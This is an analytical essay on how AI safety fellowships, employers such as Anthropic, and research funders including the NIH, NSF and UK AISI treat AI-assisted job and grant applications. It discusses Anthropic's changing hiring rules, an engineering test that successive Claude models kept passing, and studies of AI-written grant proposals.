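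The next round kept the same structure. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced a deadline of 23 December 2025, a five-week trial starting in February for about 32 people, and a research phase starting in June for about eight. Neither the announcement nor *Neel Nanda*, MATS's winter 2027 page for the stream, mentions AI. MATS's general ban may now apply, so applicants should check the current form before relying on the permission of August 2025.

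### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic encouraged its staff to use AI at work but asked job candidates not to use it when applying (Willison, 2025). Candidates had to confirm on the application form that they had read this request and agreed to it. Anthropic then asked why they wanted to work there, adding that great answers were often 200 to 400 words long. *Irony alert Anthropic says applicants* (2025) reports that Internet Archive captures show the request on most of the company's postings since at least May 2024.

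The request was sensible, though many people enjoyed its irony. Anthropic wanted to understand candidates' interest in the company and to evaluate their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". A spokesperson told Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*, that the company was looking for signs of what candidates valued. A model has no access to a particular person's reasons for wanting a particular job, so its answer is close to worthless as evidence of them. ChatGPT also didn't improve the motivation part of the cover letters in the Dutch experiment.

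A tick box can't stop candidates from using AI, though. Those who kept their promise not to use it competed against others who broke it, and Anthropic would have struggled to tell them apart by their 300-word answers.

In July 2025 the company replaced the request with separate rules for each stage, which it set out in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025):

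| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Résumé and application questions | Write the first draft yourself, then refine it with Claude |
| Take-home tests | No AI unless Anthropic says otherwise |
| Preparing for interviews | Claude may help with research, practice and questions to ask |
| Live interviews | No AI unless Anthropic says otherwise |

Anthropic tells candidates to use AI to refine their ideas, not to replace them. A candidate who led a move to a new computer platform may ask Claude for ways to quantify its impact, but not to write the answers from scratch, because the result would be generic and might describe experience they don't have. Burleigh (2025) reported in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* that Jimmy Gould, Anthropic's head of talent, described the company as still experimenting.

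Under these rules the written answers can no longer show how well someone communicates without AI, which was half the purpose of the original request. Anthropic now has to learn that from the interviews. The first-draft rule is meant to protect the other half, the candidate's own ideas and experience. The rule is good for candidates, because starting with a blank page makes them find something to say. But Anthropic sees only the final version, and detectors perform worst on text that a person and a model have both worked on. The guidance also doesn't mention the blog post that Anthropic invites candidates to put at the top of their résumé, so an assessor can't assume that the candidate wrote its first draft.

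### The engineering test that Claude kept passing

Anthropic has made an exception to the general rule by explicitly allowing AI in its take-home test for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialised chips. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) describes how the test went through three versions as Claude improved.

Candidates received slow code for an imaginary chip that Hume had simulated in Python, and had to make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. They had four hours and worked in their own editor with any AI tools they liked. Hume expected a long problem to be too hard for a model to solve completely, so candidates would still have to show their own skill. The problem had many possible improvements instead of one trick, and even strong candidates didn't have time to make them all.

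More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. The best scorer in the first batch soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. These successes are encouraging for anyone without a track record, but they don't show how many good engineers the test missed, because Anthropic doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed.

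By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have got a better score by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the starting point of a second version. This version also had a shorter limit of two hours, because four-hour slots were hard to schedule and had delayed hiring by weeks.

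The second version lasted several months. An early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped, as most people do, at what looked like a limit on the speed of the chip's memory. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick to get past the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

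Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected the idea, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still did essential work at Anthropic with AI, so they ought to be able to distinguish themselves with it in a test. Another suggestion was to require candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. Hume worried that Claude would start work immediately, while people would need about half of the two hours to understand the problem. Candidates would then spend the test trying to understand what Claude had already done, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

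Hume based the first replacement on a hard problem from work, which involved rearranging data on a chip without causing delays. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation, which Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule that out, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Many engineers have struggled with this kind of problem, so Opus 4.5 had probably learned from a lot of examples.

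The second replacement is much stranger. Candidates solve puzzles, inspired by Zachtronics' programming games, by writing very short programs with a tiny set of permitted instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat the model. Hume supplies no debugging tools. Candidates can write their own or have a model build some within minutes, and deciding which tools are worth having is part of the test.

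In early results, scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work well, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored every candidate. Hume regrets losing the realism of the original test, which worked because it resembled the job. These results date from Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may well be able to solve the puzzles.

Some applicants cheated on MATS's taste test and got top marks even though its scenario was invented, so an unfamiliar problem is evidently not enough to make a test AI-resistant. Hume checked each version against the newest Claude, and a programme that wants such a test has to do the same every few months.

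### A floor under everyone's score

When a test allows AI, the score the model gets on its own becomes the minimum, because any candidate can submit the model's answers. Suppose five candidates would score 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 if they worked on the test actively, with whatever AI help they chose, and each submits the better of their own result and the model's.

| Model's score by itself | A | B | C | D | E |
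|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With a floor of 50, the test can no longer separate the two weakest candidates, but that hardly matters to an employer who wants the best one. Opus 4 had roughly this effect, and Hume could still identify the strongest engineers. A floor of 90 gives everyone the same score and makes the test useless, as happened to the second version with Opus 4.5.

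More time can help strong applicants do better than AI alone. On the original engineering problem, the fastest human solution with unlimited time was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved by January 2026, even after many hours. That favours Nanda's 12 to 20 hours over Anthropic's two, and the two-week sprint over both. But models also do better with more time, and applicants now have far stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Nanda recommended in 2025.

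Nanda's task isn't scored by anything like a clock-cycle count, so nobody can directly measure how well a model does on its own. A mentor could still estimate this by giving the same instructions to two or three current models and reading what they produce before opening the applications. A project that closely resembles the models' projects would then count for little, even if the applicant did the work honestly. This would take the mentor an afternoon, which is little compared with the hours the applicants spend, and perhaps some money for computing.

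### What other programmes tell applicants

Several programmes tell applicants a lot about what they want but nothing about AI. In its advice, for example, SPAR asks for specific answers backed by evidence, and wants applicants who propose an experiment to explain its rationale and what data they expect. A current model can supply all of that, though SPAR's mentors may notice in the interviews if an applicant relied on one. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant to seven programmes recalls that both of their SPAR interviews, each about 30 minutes long, were about the project and their written answers.

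*Astra Fellowship*, Constellation's page for its five-month research programme in Berkeley, doesn't give a rule on AI either. Astra's empirical track gave yeedrag a compressed version of Nanda's task. Applicants got a research topic and had five hours to come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Because they didn't choose the topic, the assessment showed less of their taste than Nanda's does, but their results were easier to compare. Astra also reused scores from MATS's coding test, which banned AI but was unsupervised. yeedrag got full marks on it and knew of people who had been accepted with much lower scores.

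*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes how GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, selects fellows. Applicants submit a written application, and some then take a reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who advance do a paid work test at home, followed by a remote interview and reference checks. GovAI says on the page that it is particularly excited about strong reasoning and clear, concise writing, but doesn't specify there whether applicants may use a model to help with either.

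| Programme | Published rule on AI | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's stream, August 2025 | Recommended for code and writing | Five-week trial with a two-week sprint |
| Anthropic jobs | Depends on the stage | Take-home tests and live interviews |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Banned unless a form or test allows it | Assessments, then mentors' own tests and interviews |
| SPAR | None in its advice to applicants | Interviews with mentors |
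| Astra | None on its programme page | Research assessment, work tests and interviews |
| GovAI | None on its fellowship page | Paid work test, interview and references |

The application forms may contain rules that these pages leave out. If the forms don't say whether AI is allowed, that is the worst available policy. A scrupulous applicant will avoid AI in case it counts as cheating, a less scrupulous one will use it freely, and the assessor will compare their answers as though they had written them under the same conditions. Under a ban, even a badly enforced one, applicants would at least know what the assessor thinks the answers mean.

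### What each policy has going for it

The best reason to ban AI in applications is that researchers have to notice when a model is wrong. Much of alignment research involves reading a plausible explanation of why an AI system did something and seeing that the evidence doesn't support it. Someone who can't do this without a model's help may not be able to check the model, and a test that allows AI can hide this weakness until they are working on something that matters. A ban also removes the advantage of applicants who can afford the best models. And as Anthropic saw, some questions are about the applicant and shouldn't be answered by a model.

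All of this depends on enforcement. Suppose 100 people take an unsupervised test that bans AI. Ten pass honestly, and another 20 pass only because they used a model. Even if the programme catches half of the cheats, the other ten make up half of the remaining passes. The ban then rewards dishonesty, which is a particularly bad trait in someone whose experimental results other researchers will have to trust.

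The case for allowing AI is that it shows how applicants perform under the conditions of the job. An applicant who can direct three AI agents, spot the one that has gone wrong and discard its results is a better research engineer than one who writes everything slowly by hand, and a ban would hide the difference. When AI is allowed, honest and dishonest applicants also follow the same rules, and nobody loses a place because a detector mistook their English for AI writing or because they had a model correct it.

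Allowing AI has a weakness too, because a good result may reflect very little of the applicant's own thinking. The assessor has to look for the parts that a model would not have supplied unprompted, such as the choice of problem. A hundred applicants who ask Claude for a promising interpretability project will get many of the same suggestions, so an unusual project with a good reason behind it is some evidence of taste, although the idea could have come from a friend. The assessor can also ask which of the model's suggestions the applicant rejected.

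How well applicants check work is harder to observe but is probably better evidence of their thinking. Hume notes that engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, and working out how to verify that everything is correct, and that these skills are hard to test objectively in a short time. An assessor could give applicants an AI-written analysis containing several real mistakes and let them use any tools they like to find the mistakes. As with Hume's tests, someone would first have to confirm that a model can't find all the mistakes on its own.

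The two policies can also apply to different stages, as they do at Anthropic. It is easiest to allow AI in work done at home and exclude it from live conversations. In yeedrag's interview for Astra, a Google DeepMind researcher gave them a coding problem and about seven minutes to solve it. They didn't finish but explained how they would have, and the interviewer seemed satisfied. The interviewer then asked about a research proposal from yeedrag's application, which they hadn't thought about for some time. They were sure afterward that they had done badly, but another mentor made them an offer.

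Nanda can do without interviews because the trial pays about 32 people to spend five weeks showing what they can do. A mentor without the budget for a trial can still set an open-ended task and allow AI, but should then interview the applicants with the best write-ups before choosing one.

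## How funders read AI-assisted grant applications

For a funder, the plan matters as well as the person, because a funder usually pays for a particular plan, may never speak to the applicant, and sees little of the work until a report arrives months later. A mentor, by contrast, chooses a person to work with and can change the project afterwards.

AI help can improve a grant applicant's plan without making the applicant better able to carry it out. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is sound and the applicant can carry it out, and each has an independent 50% chance, so the project has a 25% chance of success. If a model's criticism raises the chance that the plan is sound to 80%, the project's chance of success rises to 40%, which benefits the funder. But a funder who assumes from the plan that the applicant also has an 80% chance of being able to carry it out will expect a 64%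 chance of success. Funders therefore have more reason than mentors to welcome AI help, but they still need separate evidence of the applicant's ability.

Funders had good reason to look beyond the proposal even before applicants could use AI. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.2. A standard formula gives the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of *k* reviewers, where *r* is the correlation between single reviewers:

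panel correlation = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three reviewers on each panel, the correlation is still only 0.43.

### The MATS Residency: relaxed about prose, strict about records

MATS bans AI-written text in applications to its fellowship but welcomes AI help with applications to its Residency, a newer programme for experienced researchers. The Residency supports up to 30 people a year, for 6 to 24 months each, to pursue their own research plans.

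Applicants to the Residency have to disclose briefly whether and how they used AI. MATS wants the application to reflect their own reasoning and judgement, and explicitly lets people whose first language isn't English use AI to make their writing clearer. Besides a CV and some short written answers, it asks for:

- a brief plan, which must explain how the work would reduce the risks from AI;
- one work sample, such as a paper, a code repository or a policy analysis;
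- two references from people who can speak directly about the quality of the applicant's work.

Shortlisted applicants then have an interview or a paid work test.

MATS doesn't explain why its two programmes have opposite rules, but the most likely reason is that they select different people. Many fellowship applicants have little to show except their answers. The Residency's Bridge track is for people moving into AI safety from nearby fields, and MATS describes it as unsuitable for anyone new to research. A funder has less need to worry about who wrote the cover note when it can examine years of an applicant's work.

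MATS promises not to reject anyone for disclosed AI use, but reviewers do consider it when judging how much an application reflects the applicant's own thinking. An applicant who discloses that a model suggested the main hypothesis could therefore lose a close decision to one who doesn't disclose the same thing. The disclosure also seems to cover only the preparation of the application, so reviewers would have to ask separately whether a repository from 2026 is mostly Claude's work.

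MATS also asks people founding a new research agenda or organisation what they will test in their first 90 days, and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. A model can write a sensible answer to this too, but MATS can check the answer three months later, which it can't do with a well-phrased statement of motivation.

### Whose ideas is the funder paying for?

A grantmaker wrote on the EA Forum that they prefer human-written applications because, when a model has written all the prose, they find it hard to tell whether the applicant supplied the ideas and reasoning. They see a grant as a bet on the applicant's abilities as well as on the project.

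The same grantmaker recognised that an applicant could also write every word by hand and get every idea from a model. They hoped that the writing would at least make the applicant understand the plan, but they would still prefer the ideas to be the applicant's own. They usually talk to applicants and see their work in other ways, so the prose isn't their only evidence. If a project depended on the applicant communicating with people who dislike AI writing, they would be stricter and might reject an application that looked AI-written or ask for a new one. That seems fair, because the prose is then a sample of the work that the grant would pay for.

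Other funders have relied on competition to discourage AI-written answers. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on AI tools for reasoning and coordination. The foundation reportedly allowed AI help but warned applicants that purely AI-written answers were unlikely to stand out. The warning can work without an AI detector because a model tends to give many applicants similar answers.

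Manifund, a website where people propose projects and donors fund them, ran an essay prize in April 2026 on how to manage a coming surge of donations. Austin's *Manifund essay prize* gave the terms as "AI use permitted; disclosure required". The organisers later hid about half of the entries from the public list because they judged them too weak. AI use correlated with low quality, though it wasn't the criterion for hiding entries. One entrant, who had disclosed help from a model, complained that the rules hadn't mentioned a quality bar. The organisers were entitled to have one, but an entrant who reads only that AI is allowed can easily conclude that AI prose won't count against them.

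### Alignment funders without a published rule

Manifund doesn't seem to have published a rule on using AI to write grant proposals, as opposed to prize essays. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that invites short expressions of interest in AI governance work, doesn't seem to have a general public rule either, though its forms may contain one.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and EA Funds, which ran it, launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000 and totalling just under $35 million. Neither the new fund's announcement nor its page, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, has a rule on AI-written applications. The fund takes applications all year from individuals and organisations and hopes to answer them quickly, so its small team has good reason to want applications that are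 easy to judge.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) led the largest of these programmes, the Alignment Project, which offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. Neither UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* nor the 23 pages of answers in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) contains a rule on AI-written text. First-round applicants had up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier research outputs by their team.

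UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the three statements in each application ran to full length, 800 applications would contain 960,000 words of statements, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60.

Each shortlisted applicant spent about four weeks working on the full proposal with an AISI expert, called a research sponsor. A sponsor who watches an applicant respond to criticism for a month should learn more about the applicant's thinking than someone who only reads the finished proposal. But AISI kept sponsors off the final panel so that they wouldn't argue for their own applicants. The panel read a plan that an expert had helped improve, without a direct account of who had contributed what. This makes sense for a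 funder that mainly wants good projects, but it would be a strange way to choose a research fellow.

The programme is now closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar one in 2026 as unlikely.

### Rules at the large science funders

Large science funders have been more explicit. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) summarises the rules of two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In June 2026, seven British organisations revised their shared rules in the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*. In Denmark, Wooding and Gilbert's *Generative AI in Grant Applications* (2025) combined suggestions from a workshop of almost 100 scientists into a draft policy for foundations.

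| Rules | What applicants may use AI for | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Limited parts of the preparation | Not specified in the summary |
| NSF | Allowed, but applicants answer for accuracy and originality | Encouraged |
| British joint statement | Language, code, summaries and developing hypotheses, but not whole sections without human involvement | Best practice |
| Danish draft policy | Language, checking the argument's flow, brainstorming and exploring literature | Required, with tick boxes |

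Individual funders can be stricter than the British statement. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare AI use, with some exceptions.

The funders disagree mainly about whether AI may help with an applicant's ideas. The British funders let applicants use a model to help develop the hypothesis, while the NIH said in July 2025 that it won't consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original work. The NIH's position is closer to a mentor's concern, but it is hard to enforce from the finished proposal alone. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) reports that the NIH doesn't ask who wrote an application.

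The tick boxes in the Danish draft make disclosure quick and easy to compare, but they are crude. "Brainstorming" could mean that a model suggested an acronym or the whole experiment. Wooding and Gilbert found that 30 of 88 grant holders had used AI in applications by late 2024, mostly for tasks such as phrasing. Some of the workshop's participants already worried that AI would make applicants' skill hard to judge.

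Severe penalties might encourage honesty. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows the agency, one of the Alignment Project's partners, to bar people indefinitely for research misconduct involving AI, but someone has to prove the misconduct first.

The NIH also limits how many applications a lead researcher can submit. The limit has been six since the deadline of 25 September 2025, according to thesify's *NIH AI Grant Applications 2026*, and it applies per calendar year, according to Griffin's *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (2026). A researcher who could generate twenty proposals now has to choose the best six, which takes some judgement. But the limit is the same for strong and weak researchers, so it saves reviewers' time more than it restores the proposal's value as a signal. It would do even less for a fund whose applicants mostly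 send one proposal each.

### AI-assisted proposals did better at the NIH

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI text helps applicants. It covers about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities, as well as 131,000 public awards. All had start dates between 2021 and 2025, so applicants will have written nearly all of the proposals before the NIH's new rules.

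The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, compared the words in the two versions, and used the differences to estimate the share of sentences in later abstracts that a model had modified. Abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one in which a model had typically modified roughly 10% to 15% of sentences. The study is therefore mostly about people who used AI for part of the text.

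Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement (the 25th). They compared each researcher's proposals with one another, so the difference isn't just because better scientists use more AI. They found no significant difference at the NSF.

It isn't clear that AI misled the NIH's reviewers. Projects with high AI involvement produced about 5% more papers, but no significant increase in highly cited ones. Perhaps clearer writing helped reviewers see which projects were workable, or the researchers may also have used AI to write their papers faster. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers reward incremental projects that will yield several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit this template.

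The finding about originality may matter more for alignment. Qian and colleagues used a program to represent each abstract's meaning as a list of numbers, then scored its distinctiveness by its average distance from all the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. Awards with high AI involvement ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness at the NSF and four points lower at the NIH. When a model rewrote old abstracts without changing their content, their distinctiveness hardly changed, so style alone doesn't seem to explain the lower rankings.

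This is still a correlation. A scientist may ask a model for more help with a routine follow-up than with a strange new idea, in which case AI didn't make the project routine. A shift of four or five points is also weak evidence about any single applicant. But it would be a concern for a young field that needs new approaches if hundreds of proposals became more like what funders paid for last year.

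*Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) estimates that AI generated about 20% of the abstracts for Japanese projects funded in fiscal 2026, including some by full professors. Funders therefore can't assume that AI prose comes from a beginner.

### Small grants as a test

Funders can also learn about applicants by giving them a small grant and seeing what they do with it. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds offers small grants mainly to get projects started, but these grants could also serve as work tests that last for months.

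Suppose a funder has $600,000 and many polished proposals, 29% of them from strong applicants, as in the earlier example with AI. Four grants of $150,000 would reach 1.1 strong applicants on average. The funder could instead give twelve people $25,000 each, then give the two with the best early results a further $150,000 each. If those results reliably identified the strong applicants, an average of 1.9 of the two larger grants would go to strong applicants, even though the funder had spent half its money on the small grants.

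Progress reports would be less reliable evidence of real results, because a grantee can have a model write those too. The funder would need to look at the data and code, or talk to the grantee. A 20-minute call with each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applicants would have taken about 34 hours, which would cost little compared with the grants. Small grants also suit people with savings, since someone supporting a family may be unable to leave a job for $25,000 and a chance of more.

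### Who loses when references count for more

In 2021, Wentworth relayed three ways to win a grant: an unusually convincing application, good online writing, or a reference from somebody the fund trusts. AI has weakened the first two as evidence. The reference has held up better because the referee still vouches for the applicant even if a model drafted the letter, but it is also the hardest of the three for a newcomer to get.

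Suppose that 8 of the 20 strong candidates and 4 of the 80 weak ones in the earlier pool know somebody the funder trusts. If the funder supports only these 12, two-thirds of those supported will be strong, compared with 60% when funders relied on polished posts before AI. But the funder will miss 12 strong candidates, compared with 8 before. Candidates who lacked a good post in 2021 could write one in a month, but they couldn't gain a connection such as a well-known former supervisor that quickly.

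Judging applicants on past work also favours insiders. AISI told people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had successfully delivered work in the field. Lead applicants to the Alignment Project also needed an employment contract with the organisation hosting the grant, so most PhD students couldn't be lead applicants. But AISI welcomed independent researchers and usually paired them with an organisation that could manage the money.

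An outsider with good ideas but poor English can now use AI to write a clear proposal, and *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* acknowledges that this could widen access. The gain will be small if funders respond to everyone's clearer proposals by relying on personal connections.

The Residency's rules partly address this problem. MATS doesn't require a PhD or a long list of publications, and referees can vouch for confidential work. But its Anchor track, a two-year research post, requires referees who have directly supervised or evaluated the applicant, and someone who taught themselves alignment in the evenings may have none.

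A funder could reserve some small grants for people without trusted referees and choose among them using a work sample and a call. It could also accept referees it doesn't know and ask them for details, such as what the applicant did when an experiment failed. A detailed account from an unknown referee is more useful than a reference from a famous researcher who met the applicant twice.
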